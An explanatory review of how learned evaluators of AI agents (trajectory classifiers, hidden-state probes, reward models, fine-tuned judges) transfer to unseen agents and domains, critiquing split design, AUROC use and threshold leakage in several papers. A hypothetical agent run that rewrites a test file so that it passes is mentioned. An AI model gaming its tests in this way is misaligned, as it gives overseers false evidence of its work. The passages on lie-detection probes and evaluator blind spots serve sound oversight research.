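# How learned evaluators of AI agents generalise to unseen strategies and domains, and how to report it

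## What is a learned evaluator, and what does it mean for one to transfer?

A learned evaluator is a classifier or scoring model trained on labelled examples to judge an AI agent's behaviour. The agent is a language model that takes an action, such as running a command or editing a file, receives the result, and repeats this until it stops. The evaluator takes in some record of this process and returns a score for a property such as whether the run will succeed or whether the agent is deceiving its user. Developers want learned evaluators because full benchmark runs and human reviewers are expensive, and agents now produce more work than anyone has time to check.

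Coding agents are a simple example. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues from 12 Python repositories, and an agent solves an issue when its patch passes the accompanying tests. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 7,805 recorded runs on this benchmark by 16 agents, all with known outcomes. They trained classifiers on the runs of 15 agents and applied them to the runs of the sixteenth, repeating this until each agent had been held out once. They wanted to predict outcomes early, so that a run could be stopped once its result looked settled. More generally, an evaluator learns from labels in one set of data (the source) and judges another (the target), and it transfers to the extent that it remains accurate on the target.

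### What evaluators read, and where the labels come from

Trajectory classifiers read the trajectory, the sequence of actions and observations in one run. The trajectory usually has to be condensed first. Shi and colleagues use a program that turns the run so far into several hundred numbers: counts of edits and test runs, steps since the last error, signs that the agent keeps repeating itself, a compressed representation of the text, and the overlap between the files the agent has touched and the reference solution, if the benchmark publishes one. An ensemble of decision trees then converts these numbers into a score.

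Much shorter lists can work too. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a classifier with only 12 rule-based features, such as whether the agent verifies its work before declaring it done. It reached an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.74 (a measure of ranking, explained below, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A classifier that had only the task categories and the skills appearing in each run reached 0.48 to 0.56. These results come from ordinary cross-validation, so they are evidence about which features predict success but provide little evidence about transfer.

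*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) describes Precog-RM, a system that learns which features to use during training. A frozen text encoder turns each action and observation into a vector, and a small neural network condenses the sequence of vectors into a single point. Precog-RM then measures whether a new run's point is closer to the average point for successful runs or for failed runs of the same task. It therefore needs labelled runs of each new task, by default four successes and four failures.

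A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's hidden state as input. The model processes text through a stack of layers, and after each layer every token has a vector of numbers, called its hidden state. The probe is usually linear, which means it multiplies each coordinate of that vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. The model's own weights stay frozen. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trains one probe for each pairing of layer and candidate token position, selects one, and runs it on the test set only once.

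The labels for coding probes again come from running code. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, to predict whether its program will pass the unit tests. The probe's AUROC on held-out tasks was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. That baseline matters as much as the main result, because a probe can score well by detecting something as simple as prompt length. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, probed agents while they worked. After every edit, they parsed the program and ran its tests to determine whether the code was well formed, whether it passed every test, whether fewer tests failed than at the start, and whether the agent had broken something that used to work. Their best probe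 for full correctness reached 0.83. However, a probe's weights are specific to one model's coordinates, so a new model normally needs a new probe.

A reward model scores attempts so that another procedure can use the scores to train an agent or pick the best of several attempts. The one in *SWE-Master* (2026) takes a coding agent's patch and its context, and generates a simulated test report and a predicted reward. It was trained on the real test reports and rewards from earlier patches. *SWE-RM* (2025) presents another reward model for coding agents, which scores attempts without executing code.

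Fine-tuned judges are language models trained further on examples of judging. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, study the most common form, in which the judge reads a question and two responses and names the better one, with or without an explanation. They started from questions with known answers and paired a correct response with an incorrect one from the same model, so every pair has a right verdict. Answers to questions are much simpler than agent trajectories, so findings about these judges apply to agents only by analogy. The kinds of evaluator overlap, since Shi and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model to read raw trajectories and do the same job as their decision trees.

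An automatic checker produces nearly all of these labels, so they are easy to produce but miss whatever the checker misses. In SWE-bench, for example, "success" means that the tests passed. No such checker exists for deception, so researchers have to rely on human labels or on staged situations where they already know the answer.

### New agents and new kinds of task

A scaffold is the software around a model that supplies its prompts, tools and control loop. An agent configuration is one combination of model, scaffold, prompt and settings, and changing any of these makes a new configuration. A strategy is the pattern of behaviour an agent follows, such as reproducing a bug before trying to fix it. A domain is the environment, benchmark or kind of content the cases come from.

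An evaluator can transfer to a new agent attempting the same tasks, or to a new kind of task. Singh and colleagues treat a judge's input as a draw from Q × R × R, where Q is the distribution of questions and R the distribution of responses. This is a simplification, because a response depends on its question. A test can replace R and keep Q, or the reverse. Gill and colleagues test both kinds of transfer with the same system, leaving out of training either some of their three models or some of their three benchmarks, which cover customer service, function calling and clinical diagnosis. Silva and colleagues test only transfer to new tasks, by training probes on one coding benchmark and applying them unchanged to another.

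An intermediate case is an unseen task of a familiar kind, such as a new GitHub issue from the same benchmark. Singh and colleagues' unseen questions are an example, because they come from the same pool as the training questions. This is a weaker test than a new domain, and "generalises to unseen tasks" often refers only to this case.

An agent's configuration and strategy can change independently, which complicates the agent axis. Suppose a developer replaces the model in a coding agent with its successor, and the successor works just as the old one did: it writes a script that reproduces the bug, changes one line, runs the tests and submits. The configuration is new, but a trajectory classifier's training data may already contain many runs like this one. Shi and colleagues describe a similar real run, which many different models could have produced: the agent had its reproduction script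 by step 20, made its only source edit at step 23, and spent the rest of its 45 steps on further testing.

Even if the developer leaves the model, scaffold, prompt and settings unchanged, the old agent can produce a run unlike any in the training data. For example, it might fail a dozen times to solve an issue, then rewrite the test file so that the test passes. Chance can also play a part, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. Gill and colleagues work with tasks on which identical starting conditions lead to success in some runs and failure in others, so the difference must arise during the run.

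Experimenters can hold out a configuration by deleting its runs from the training data, but to hold out a strategy they must first decide which runs share it. Most tests of transfer to "new agents" therefore use new configurations, whose behaviour may differ a little or a lot from what was in the training data.

### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

Most evaluators output a score, say between 0 and 1, where higher means success is more likely. A threshold turns the score into a verdict. In an example with five runs, the two that succeeded (the positives) scored 0.9 and 0.4, and the three that failed (the negatives) scored 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2.

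At a threshold of 0.5, the evaluator calls the runs scored 0.9 and 0.7 successes, and is right about one of them. Precision is the share of positive calls that are correct, here 1/2. The false positive rate is the share of failed runs that the evaluator calls successes, here 1/3. Raising the threshold to 0.8 gives a precision of 1 and a false positive rate of 0, but the evaluator then calls only one run a success. When Shi and colleagues raised the threshold of their success classifier on SWE-bench Verified from 0.75 to 0.95, its precision rose from 88.3% to 93.9%, but the share of runs it decided fell from 50.0% to 20.4%.

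Unlike the false positive rate, precision depends on how common the positives are. Suppose an evaluator labels 80% of successful runs and 10% of failed ones as successes. For an agent that succeeds in 500 of 1,000 runs, it labels 400 successful runs and 50 failed ones as successes, a precision of 89%. For a weaker agent that succeeds in 100 of 1,000, those counts are 80 and 90, and precision drops to 47%, even though the evaluator is equally good at telling successful runs from failed ones in both cases.

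Calibration asks whether the scores work as probabilities: of the runs with a score near 0.8, do about 80% succeed? A common summary is the expected calibration error. It sorts cases into bins by score, takes the gap between average score and actual success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases. In *SWE-RM*, a reward model trained on 500 examples had an error of 0.481, about seven times that of a model trained on 100,000. Researchers can often repair calibration afterwards. Shi and colleagues use Platt scaling, which replaces a score s with

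p = σ(a · logit(s) + b),

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, logit is its inverse, and a and b are two numbers fitted on held-out data. As long as a is positive, the order of the cases stays the same.

AUROC depends only on that order. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of positives caught against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. It is also the probability that a randomly chosen positive has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. The five runs above make 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of one success and one failure. The success at 0.9 scores higher than all three failures. The success at 0.4 scores higher than the failures at 0.3 and 0.2 but lower than the one at 0.7. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. If we reverse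 the score by replacing each s with 1 − s, only one pair is in the right order and AUROC is 0.17. An AUROC far below 0.5 therefore means that the score does separate successes from failures, but tends to rank failures higher.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when a threshold fails. Squaring the five scores gives 0.81 and 0.16 for the successes and 0.49, 0.09 and 0.04 for the failures. AUROC is still 0.83, but at a threshold of 0.5 the evaluator now labels one of the five a success instead of two.

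AUROC also depends on which pairs of runs are pooled. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two tasks from the Django web framework, each attempted ten times by the same agent. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A failure predictor that ignores what happens in each run could give every attempt at the easy task a score of 0.1 and every attempt at the hard task 0.9. Pairing each of the ten failures with each of the ten successes gives 100 pairs. The predictor orders 81 correctly, ties on 18 and gets one wrong, so its AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. Within either task it ties on every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5. The predictor can tell a hard task from an easy one, which helps in deciding where to allocate computing power but not in deciding which run to stop.

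### Why the labels are always older

Evaluators are needed for runs whose outcomes are still unknown. These runs come from the latest version of an agent, and a team tuning an agent repeatedly changes its prompt, scaffold or model. Each change creates a configuration with no labelled runs. Collecting new labels for every version would bring back the expense that the evaluator is meant to avoid. Shi and colleagues cite costs of $715 to $935 for one pass of a frontier model over SWE-bench Verified. Their method needs finished, labelled runs on the benchmark in question, so the shortage is worse for a new benchmark, which has none.

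Old labels become less useful for training judges as models improve. Singh and colleagues trained judges on the responses of weaker, mostly older models and tested them on those of stronger, newer ones. On a set of olympiad-style maths problems, accuracy was lower on the newer responses for every judge and every training method. That drop alone could mean that better models make subtler mistakes, which any judge would find harder to catch. Comparing judges on the same newer responses gives better evidence, and there the judges retrained on up-to-date data beat the older ones in every case, by up to 7.6 percentage points.

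A team can run into this problem even if it never changes its agent. In the experiments in *SWE-RM*, a reward model picks the best of k attempts at a task. More attempts should help, but with reward models trained on fewer than 5,000 examples, results sometimes got worse as k grew. *SWE-RM* attributes this to the greater chance that a larger batch contains a trajectory unlike anything in the training data. If the reward model mistakenly gives one such trajectory the highest score, it picks that attempt over better ones.

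## How must the test be built so that the unseen cases are really unseen?

Whether a test measures transfer depends on how researchers split their labelled runs into training and test data. The grid below covers two domains and four agent configurations, each of which combines one of two models with one of two scaffolds. Each number stands for all the runs of one configuration in one domain.

| | Coding | Customer service |
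|---|---|---|
| Model 1 in scaffold 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Model 1 in scaffold 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Model 2 in scaffold 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Model 2 in scaffold 2 | 7 | 8 |

Suppose the new agent is model 2 in scaffold 2, and the new domain is customer service. The usual designs, roughly from weakest to strongest, use these cells:

| Design | Train on | Test on | What is new in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split of cases | part of every cell | the rest of every cell | the individual run |
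| Split by task | some tasks in every cell | the other tasks in every cell | the task |
| Leave one configuration out | 1–6 | 7, 8 | the pairing of model and scaffold |
| Remove the shared model | 1–4 | 7, 8 | the model |
| Remove the shared scaffold | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 7, 8 | the scaffold |
| Leave one domain out | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | the domain |
| Hold out both | 1, 3, 5 | 8 | the configuration and the domain |

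### What each split tests

A random split puts runs of the same agent on the same task in both the training and test sets. Gill and colleagues generated 50 runs per task with each model, so under such a split almost every test run would have dozens of near-copies in training. The problem gets worse when the cases are parts of runs. Shi and colleagues cut each trajectory into prefixes (no steps, the first step, the first two steps, and so on) and label every prefix with the outcome of the full run. If the first 22 steps of a run were in training and the first 23 in the test set, an evaluator could get the right answer by matching the two prefixes. They avoid this by keeping all prefixes of a run in the same set.

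Splitting by task removes these near-copies and tests the evaluator on new tasks of a familiar kind. But every agent in the test also appears in training, so a developer can't use the result to predict how well the evaluator will work when the agent changes.

Leaving one configuration out does address that, but the held-out agent may differ only slightly from the others. All of Shi and colleagues' runs on SWE-bench Verified use the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, so holding out an agent there means holding out a model. Their 16 models come from eight families, so for at least nine of them, the training data still includes another model from the same family when each is held out.

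Their runs on TerminalBench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, allow a stricter test because the 37 configurations mix several scaffolds with several models. If the held-out agent is Claude Opus 4.5 in the Claude Code scaffold, for example, other agents in the pool use the same model or the same scaffold. Shi and colleagues ran the test twice, once after deleting every training run with the held-out agent's model and once after deleting every run with its scaffold. Removing the scaffold reduced the success classifier's performance more, which a plain leave-one-out test could not have shown. Neither version removes both, so the training data still includes either the agent's model or its scaffold. Removing both would leave only cells 1 and 2 in the grid. Removing Opus 4.5 also leaves Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same developer, in the training data.

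Leaving out a domain tests something different from leaving out a configuration, and it isn't always harder. The agents are still familiar to the evaluator, but the tools, the wording and often the criteria for success change.

A team that uses an old evaluator on a new agent and a new benchmark faces both changes at once. The matching test wastes data because it trains on three cells of the grid, tests on one and discards the other four. Gill and colleagues hold out the same third of each benchmark's tasks for all three models, so every test on a new model is also a test on new tasks. However, their main experiments change the model and the benchmark separately. They come closest to changing both in an ablation, an experiment that varies one part of the system at a time, where they trained on one model's customer-service runs and tested on all three models' runs on the other two benchmarks.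 Both the model and the benchmark are new in four of those six cells, but the reported average also includes the two cells where only the benchmark is new.

### New agents on known tasks

Shi and colleagues' leave-one-agent-out test is a test of new agents on known tasks. The other 15 agents' runs on the same 500 issues stay in the training data, and they describe no step that removes the test agent's tasks. They call the protocol "task-partitioned", but the partition they describe separates the runs used to fit the trees from a validation set used for calibration.

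A similar problem arose earlier in image classification. In one dataset of handwritten digits, each domain is an angle of rotation, and the usual version rotates the same 1,000 digits to every angle. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, regarded this as a leak of test data and gave each angle its own digits. Shi and colleagues allow the overlap deliberately, because their system is meant for teams that run one agent after another on the same benchmark. But the overlap means a classifier could score well by recognising hard and easy issues, without learning much from what the agent does.

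A simple baseline would show how far that goes. For agent a and task t, it predicts the share of the other agents that solved the task:

b(a, t) = (1 / (N − 1)) · Σ y(a′, t), summed over all agents a′ other than a,

where N is the number of agents and y(a′, t) is 1 if agent a′ solved the task and 0 if it failed. If 14 of the 15 other agents solved an issue, the baseline gives the new agent a 93% chance before it has taken a single step. For a fair comparison, the baseline should decide the same share of runs as the classifier, which is 34.8% at the recommended setting on SWE-bench Verified. If the baseline were right on 93% of them and the classifier on 95%, reading the trajectory would be worth two percentage points.

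Shi and colleagues don't report this baseline. They compare their decision trees with a neural network, two linear models and a fine-tuned language model, all of which learn from the same pool of runs and could pick up task difficulty.

Their ablations provide only indirect evidence of how much the classifier relies on recognising the task. Removing the features that encode the task description lowered accuracy from 95.0% to 94.5%, but other features still identify the task: the length of its text, the repository, the difficulty rating, the size of the reference patch and the number of tests. The zero-step prefixes contain nothing the agent has done, so a classifier trained on them can only learn how other agents fared on similar tasks, which is very close to the pass-rate baseline.

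The best evidence that behaviour matters is that removing all the behavioural features at once cut the share of runs decided from 34.8% to 23.4%, while accuracy was almost unchanged at 94.7%. This suggests that the counts of edits, errors and test runs help the evaluator decide more runs. It's unclear how much of the remaining 23.4% comes from knowing the task, because the features still included the text of the agent's actions.

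Another solution is a metric that task difficulty can't affect. Gill and colleagues calculate AUROC within each task and then average the results. On this measure, the pass-rate baseline would get exactly 0.5. But tasks on which an agent always succeeds or always fails drop out of the test.

The distinction matters most when a new model solves issues that none of its 15 predecessors could solve. An evaluator that relies on task difficulty will label those runs failures, and they are probably the runs the model's developers care about most.

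### Domains that are new in name only

A held-out domain can still share with the training domains whatever features the evaluator relies on. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) trained a linear probe to tell lies from honest answers in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open language model. The questions covered geography, science and history, with 12 facts in each. Training on each subject and testing on each of the other two gave six cross-domain tests, and the probe's AUROC was 1.000 in all six.

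However, every lie came from a prompt with the same role-play template, which invites the model to play a fiction game, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question. The subject changed between training and test, but this difference in prompts did not, so a probe that detected only the template would also have scored 1.000 six times. Nyoma concedes that the probe may have learned this surface structure.

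Nyoma later ran a harder test that added a second way of eliciting lies, a bluffing game in which the model has to make the user believe something false. It also tested transfer across three model families. Hidden states from different models aren't directly comparable, so Nyoma described each one by its similarity to that model's hidden states on a fixed set of 48 neutral prompts. When both the model family and the type of prompt changed, the mean AUROC was 0.821, which is well above chance and better evidence of a general signal than the six perfect scores.

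Prompt length remains a problem because lie prompts were longer than honest ones. To control for this, Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler and repeated the tests of transfer between model families. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 remained high, at 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. Phi-3 reacts unusually strongly to the filler, and Nyoma could not determine whether length or the filler itself caused the drop. In both formats, the model also lies because the prompt tells it to, so neither tests lies a model tells on its own initiative.

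Researchers could catch many such cases by training a trivial classifier on prompt length, or on whether certain template words occur, and running it through the same cross-domain test. If it transfers as well as the probe, the domains are too alike to show that the probe detects deception.

### Choosing settings by the held-out result

Even a well-designed split fails if the researcher uses the test results to build the evaluator. The researcher has to choose the layer a probe reads, the training checkpoint, the threshold, and which of several candidate probes to report. Making any of these choices by the held-out result effectively turns the held-out cases into training data.

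Suppose a researcher tries 30 worthless probes on 50 lies and 50 honest answers. Each probe has a true AUROC of 0.5, but the measured values vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. If the probes are independent, the best of the 30 will score about 0.62 on average. Probes on neighbouring layers tend to give similar scores, so choosing the best layer still inflates the result, but by less.

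The standard reference on this problem is Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's study, which introduced DomainBed, software for comparing methods of domain generalisation. In this branch of machine learning, a classifier trains on several domains and then has to work on one it has never encountered. They ran nine algorithms on seven image datasets and compared three ways of choosing a model's settings:

- Pooled validation sets aside part of each training domain and picks the model that does best on these parts combined.
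- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation trains with each training domain left out in turn, and picks the settings with the best average on the missing domain.
- Oracle selection picks the model that does best on a validation set from the test domain itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include it for comparison but do not consider it a valid way to benchmark.

Oracle selection raised the average accuracy of ordinary training from 67.0% to 68.9%, but some individual results changed much more. Colored MNIST is a synthetic set of digits in which the link between colour and label changes between domains. With pooled validation, ordinary training scored 52.0% on it, and invariant risk minimisation, a method designed for this kind of problem, scored 51.8%. With oracle selection, the scores were 58.5% and 70.2%. A researcher who tuned invariant risk minimisation on the test domain and ordinary training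 on the training domains would report an advantage of 18 points for invariant risk minimisation, even though it had no advantage with pooled validation. Across all datasets, no algorithm beat ordinary training by more than about one point on average when both used the same selection method.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings, and that researchers should label results as oracle results if they used test-domain data to choose them. Their results don't show which way of choosing settings without test-domain data is best. Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation is closer to the real problem than pooled validation, but its accuracy for ordinary training was lower, at 63.8%, with most of the gap coming from Colored MNIST.

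Shi and colleagues used the true outcomes of the held-out agents to choose their recommended thresholds, which is selection on the target. On each benchmark, they tried six thresholds from 0.75 to 0.97 and recommended the lowest one at which the held-out agents' estimated success rates differed from their true rates by no more than about two percentage points on average. They applied this limit loosely, accepting a deviation of 2.1 points on TerminalBench but rejecting 2.3 on SWE-bench Verified and Toolathlon, their third benchmark. Because they chose the thresholds to keep the deviation within about two points, the fact that it stays within that limit shouldn't count as a finding.

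The resulting bias is probably small because there were only six candidates, and the paper reports full results for all of them, so a reader can apply a different rule. A cleaner procedure would hold out one agent, choose the threshold by leave-one-agent-out testing on the rest, and apply it once to the held-out agent. A comparison of architectures in the same paper worries me more, if only because readers are less likely to notice the problem.

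Shi and colleagues ran all the rival classifiers at a threshold of 0.95, which they had picked from the results of their own decision trees. One of the linear models got only 43.8% of its verdicts right at that threshold, and they never picked a separate one for it.

Gill and colleagues avoid one form of the problem by training for a fixed number of rounds and keeping the final model instead of selecting a checkpoint. But they chose their network's design in a preliminary study that measured performance on the held-out test tasks. Most design choices made little difference in that study, so this probably raised the final scores only modestly.

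Information about the target can also leak without any calculation. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes cases where a researcher adjusts settings after looking at target examples, or picks settings that did well on a public benchmark containing the target domain. The second kind of leak is hard to avoid with a benchmark as popular as SWE-bench Verified.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe another leak in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*. Researchers can follow DomainBed's rules and still use results from the test domain to narrow the range of settings beforehand. They recommend testing each trained model on several unseen domains, since one choice of settings can't suit them all equally well. In four experiments, choosing a single model for three test domains cut the gain from oracle selection by 35% to 79%.

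Yu and colleagues also found a leak through pretraining. Most of these image classifiers start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. On the OfficeHome dataset, retraining only the last layer gave 67.9% accuracy on unseen domains, compared with 65.5% for retraining the whole network. Training more of the network on the source domains lowered accuracy, so much of the apparent transfer must have come from ImageNet. Probes and fine-tuned judges may have a similar problem, because the underlying language model's training data could have included the target benchmark.

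Papers still differ in which data they use to select models. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) uses the test domain, while *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) uses only the training domains. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) also separates choosing the settings from designing the rule that chooses them. A rule can use only source data and still have been designed around earlier results on the target, so the study fixed its rule before running anything on two untouched datasets. By that standard, the two-point limit for stopping thresholds would need to be tested on a benchmark that wasn't used to set it.

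### Zero-shot and few-shot transfer

In zero-shot transfer, the evaluator gets no data from the target before giving its verdicts. In few-shot transfer, it first gets a few labelled target cases. Unsupervised domain adaptation falls between the two, because the evaluator uses target cases without their labels.

Nyoma describes the transfer between model families as zero-shot, but the method rescales the data separately for each model. Rescaling the target model's data normally requires the mean and spread of its own cases, which would make the transfer a form of adaptation. This is reasonable if a batch of target cases is available, but a monitor that has to judge a new agent's first run has no such batch.

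Gill and colleagues' system is few-shot. It uses labelled runs of each new task, four of each outcome by default, and is tested only on the remaining runs. Even in their results on an unseen model or benchmark, the system has had eight labelled runs of the task it is judging. Those labels account for much of its performance. On the customer-service benchmark, a version of the network with random weights, untrained on any source data, reached an AUROC of 0.829 with the same eight runs.

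A few-shot result needs a baseline that uses only the target labels. On new tasks from the customer-service benchmark, with one labelled run of each outcome, the system trained on source data scored 0.871 and the best classifier fitted to those two runs alone scored 0.751. With eight of each, the scores were 0.926 and 0.874, so the advantage of the source data shrank from 0.12 to 0.05. In the extreme case, a probe is refitted from scratch in every new condition and nothing transfers from the source.

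Collecting even a few labels from the target can also take many runs. If an agent solves a task one time in ten, a developer needs about 40 runs on average to collect four successes, and a task the agent has never solved has no successes to collect.

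## How well do evaluators judge agents they were not trained on?

A team that has changed its agent needs to know whether an evaluator trained on other agents still works on the new one. Shi and colleagues tested this with 21,678 labelled trajectories: 7,805 from SWE-bench Verified, 6,757 from 37 agents on TerminalBench, and 7,116 from 22 agents on Toolathlon, a set of 108 tasks that require calls to APIs and other tools. Their leave-one-agent-out design gives separate TerminalBench results for unseen models and unseen scaffolds.

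### Stopping the runs of unseen agents

Shi and colleagues' classifier uses 517 features of the run so far. Of these, 115 describe behaviour, such as when the agent first edited a file, how many files it reads per edit, and whether the number of failing tests is falling. Another 320 come from the text of the task description, the agent's actions and the environment's replies. The researchers weight each word and word pair by how distinctive it is, then compress each block of text into 64 numbers. The remaining 82 features describe the human-written reference solution and its overlap with the agent's work. TerminalBench and Toolathlon publish no reference solutions, so the classifier uses only the behaviour and text features on those benchmarks.

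Two ensembles of decision trees learn from these features, one to predict success and the other failure. Each prefix of a run with T steps gets a weight of 1/(T + 1), which keeps long runs from dominating. After every step of a new run, the ensembles output calibrated probabilities of success and failure. The system stops the run as soon as either probability reaches a threshold, and records the predicted outcome. Otherwise the agent finishes and the benchmark scores the run as usual.

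Shi and colleagues use one ensemble to predict success and another to predict failure because they think the two show up in different behaviour. But the pair may work much like one classifier with two cut-offs. Both ensembles get the same features and settings, and their labels are exact opposites. The usual loss function for yes-or-no labels treats the two labels symmetrically, so the failure ensemble should be close to a mirror image of the success ensemble.

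These are the results at the recommended thresholds. The percentages in brackets are the share of all runs that received that verdict.

| Test | Threshold | Precision of success verdicts | Precision of failure verdicts | Steps saved | Average error in an agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.95 | 93.9% (20.4%) | 96.7% (14.4%) | 26.0% | 1.1 points |
| TerminalBench, unseen model | 0.90 | 82.7% (1.6%) | 89.4% (19.3%) | 25.4% | 2.1 points |
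| TerminalBench, unseen scaffold | 0.85 | 69.0% (6.2%) | 91.8% (11.2%) | 17.7% | 2.0 points |
| Toolathlon | 0.90 | no verdicts | 96.6% (27.6%) | 23.0% | 0.9 points |

Failure verdicts were fairly reliable in every test, but success verdicts were reliable only on SWE-bench Verified. The paper's abstract gives an overall accuracy of 89% to 97%. For TerminalBench with an unseen scaffold, only the accuracy of failure verdicts falls in that range. Overall accuracy there is about 84% when both kinds of verdict are weighted by how often they occur.

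The estimated success rates are still close to the true ones, largely because the system decides about 17% of runs with an unseen scaffold and the other 83% keep their true outcomes. The rankings are close largely for the same reason. The rank correlation between the early-stopped leaderboard and the real one is between 0.959 and 0.994, but on SWE-bench Verified, for example, 65% of the runs behind the two leaderboards are identical.

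The averages also hide the fact that early stopping underrated all twelve of the top agents Shi and colleagues list, three from each of the four tests. On TerminalBench with an unseen model, the top three lost 1.2, 3.6 and 4.6 points, compared with an average loss of 2.0 across all 37 agents. The TerminalBench and Toolathlon leaderboards use only failure verdicts, and a wrong failure verdict can only lower an agent's score, so some loss was inevitable. But SWE-bench Verified uses both success and failure verdicts, and its top three agents still lost between 0.2 and 1.4 points, while the average across all 16 agents rose by 0.8.

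One likely reason is that a stronger agent can recover from a position where weaker agents usually fail. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) gives a useful way to think about this. It concerns process reward models, which score the steps of an attempt instead of only the final result, and it separates the model's own prediction error from the change in the true chance of success when a different agent continues the attempt. Let r be the evaluator's estimate for a partial run, q_old the true chance that the agents in the training data would succeed from there, and q_new the true chance for the new agent. Then

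r − q_new = (r − q_old) + (q_old − q_new).

Suppose the old agents recover from a certain position 30% of the time and the new one 60% of the time. An evaluator that outputs 0.35 is off by 0.05 for the old agents but by 0.25 for the new one. Training on more runs from the old agents can reduce the 0.05 error, but it can't change the 0.30 difference between the old and new agents' recovery rates.

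### Why a new scaffold hurts more than a new model

The system saved 25.4% of steps when the model was unseen and 17.7% when the scaffold was unseen, but those figures use different thresholds. With a threshold of 0.85 for both, the savings were 35.4% and 17.7%.

The system was also more cautious about predicting failure with an unseen scaffold than with an unseen model, but it was overconfident about predicting success. At 0.85, it issued fewer than half as many failure verdicts with the unseen scaffold, and they were slightly more precise (91.8% compared with 88.0%). It issued nearly twice as many success verdicts, and their precision fell from 81.8% to 69.0%.

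Shi and colleagues attribute this to trajectory structure. A scaffold determines how actions, feedback and milestones follow one another, so a new scaffold disrupts the behavioural features, while a new model in a familiar scaffold leaves that structure mostly intact. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of trajectory structure.

One alternative explanation is the amount of training data. Removing a scaffold and removing a model may delete very different numbers of runs, and the paper doesn't report how many remain in each case. Deleting an equal number of runs at random would have provided a control. Another explanation is that scaffolds name their tools and format their logs differently. If the program that counts edits doesn't recognise a new scaffold's edit command, the counts will be wrong even if the agent follows the usual pattern of work. Removing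 one group of features at a time could have helped to separate these explanations, but Shi and colleagues did this only on SWE-bench Verified, where every agent uses the same scaffold.

The held-out models may also have been less new than the held-out scaffolds, because the training data often included a related model from the same developer. I still expect fresh labels to be more urgent after a scaffold change than after a model change, but the evidence comes from one benchmark with six scaffolds.

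### How much accuracy is lost on a new model?

Shi and colleagues report their classifier's accuracy on new agents but not on agents in its training data, so their results don't show how much accuracy it loses on new ones. Gill and colleagues made that comparison with Precog-RM, using runs from DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking and GPT-5-mini. They chose models of very different ability, with reported success rates of 79%, 42% and 25% on one set of customer-service tasks.

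Precog-RM's frozen text encoder turns each action and observation into 3,072 numbers. A learned projection reduces these to 128, and a two-layer transformer processes the whole sequence. The average of its outputs is the point z that represents the run. The network gets no information about the order of the steps, because adding it lowered performance in preliminary tests.

Precog-RM then compares z with two prototypes: c₁, the average point of the task's four labelled successes, and c₀, the average point of its four labelled failures. The predicted chance of success is

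p = exp(−d(z, c₁)) / (exp(−d(z, c₁)) + exp(−d(z, c₀))),

where d is the ordinary straight-line distance. If the new run is at distance 1 from the success prototype and 2 from the failure prototype, p is 0.73.

Training simulates this situation 10,000 times. Each time, the program picks a task, forms the prototypes from eight runs of that task, predicts the outcomes of eight other runs, and adjusts the projection and the transformer to improve those predictions.

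Gill and colleagues trained separate versions on the runs of one, two or all three models and tested each version on all three. For comparison, the table includes two methods that learn nothing from other tasks or models: the same network with random weights, and a support vector machine (a standard classifier) fitted only to the eight labelled runs. The averages for these two methods are calculated from the paper's results on its three benchmarks.

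| What the evaluator learned from, besides the eight labelled runs | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (network with random weights) | 0.77 |
| Nothing (support vector machine) | 0.79 |
| Runs of one other model | 0.795 |
| Runs of two other models | 0.835 |
| Runs that include the judged model's own | about 0.86 |

Training an evaluator on one other model instead of the judged model lowers its score by about 0.065, and adding a second model recovers more than half of that loss. But an evaluator trained on one other model does about as well as a support vector machine trained without data from any other model or task. Most of the 0.795 comes from the eight labelled runs, which the judged model produced. The support vector machine was tested on a slightly different set of tasks, so the comparison is inexact, but this is unlikely to change the conclusion.

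The improvement from adding a second model is evidence of transfer, but some of it may come from extra tasks rather than from the variety of models. Gill and colleagues attribute it entirely to variety because every model attempted the same tasks. However, they trained only on tasks where a model had at least eight successes and eight failures. On the function-calling benchmark, 93 tasks met this condition for DeepSeek-V3.2 but only 36 for GPT-5-mini, so adding DeepSeek's runs to GPT-5-mini's brings in at least 57 new tasks, as well as many more runs.

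### Judges and reward models on newer models' outputs

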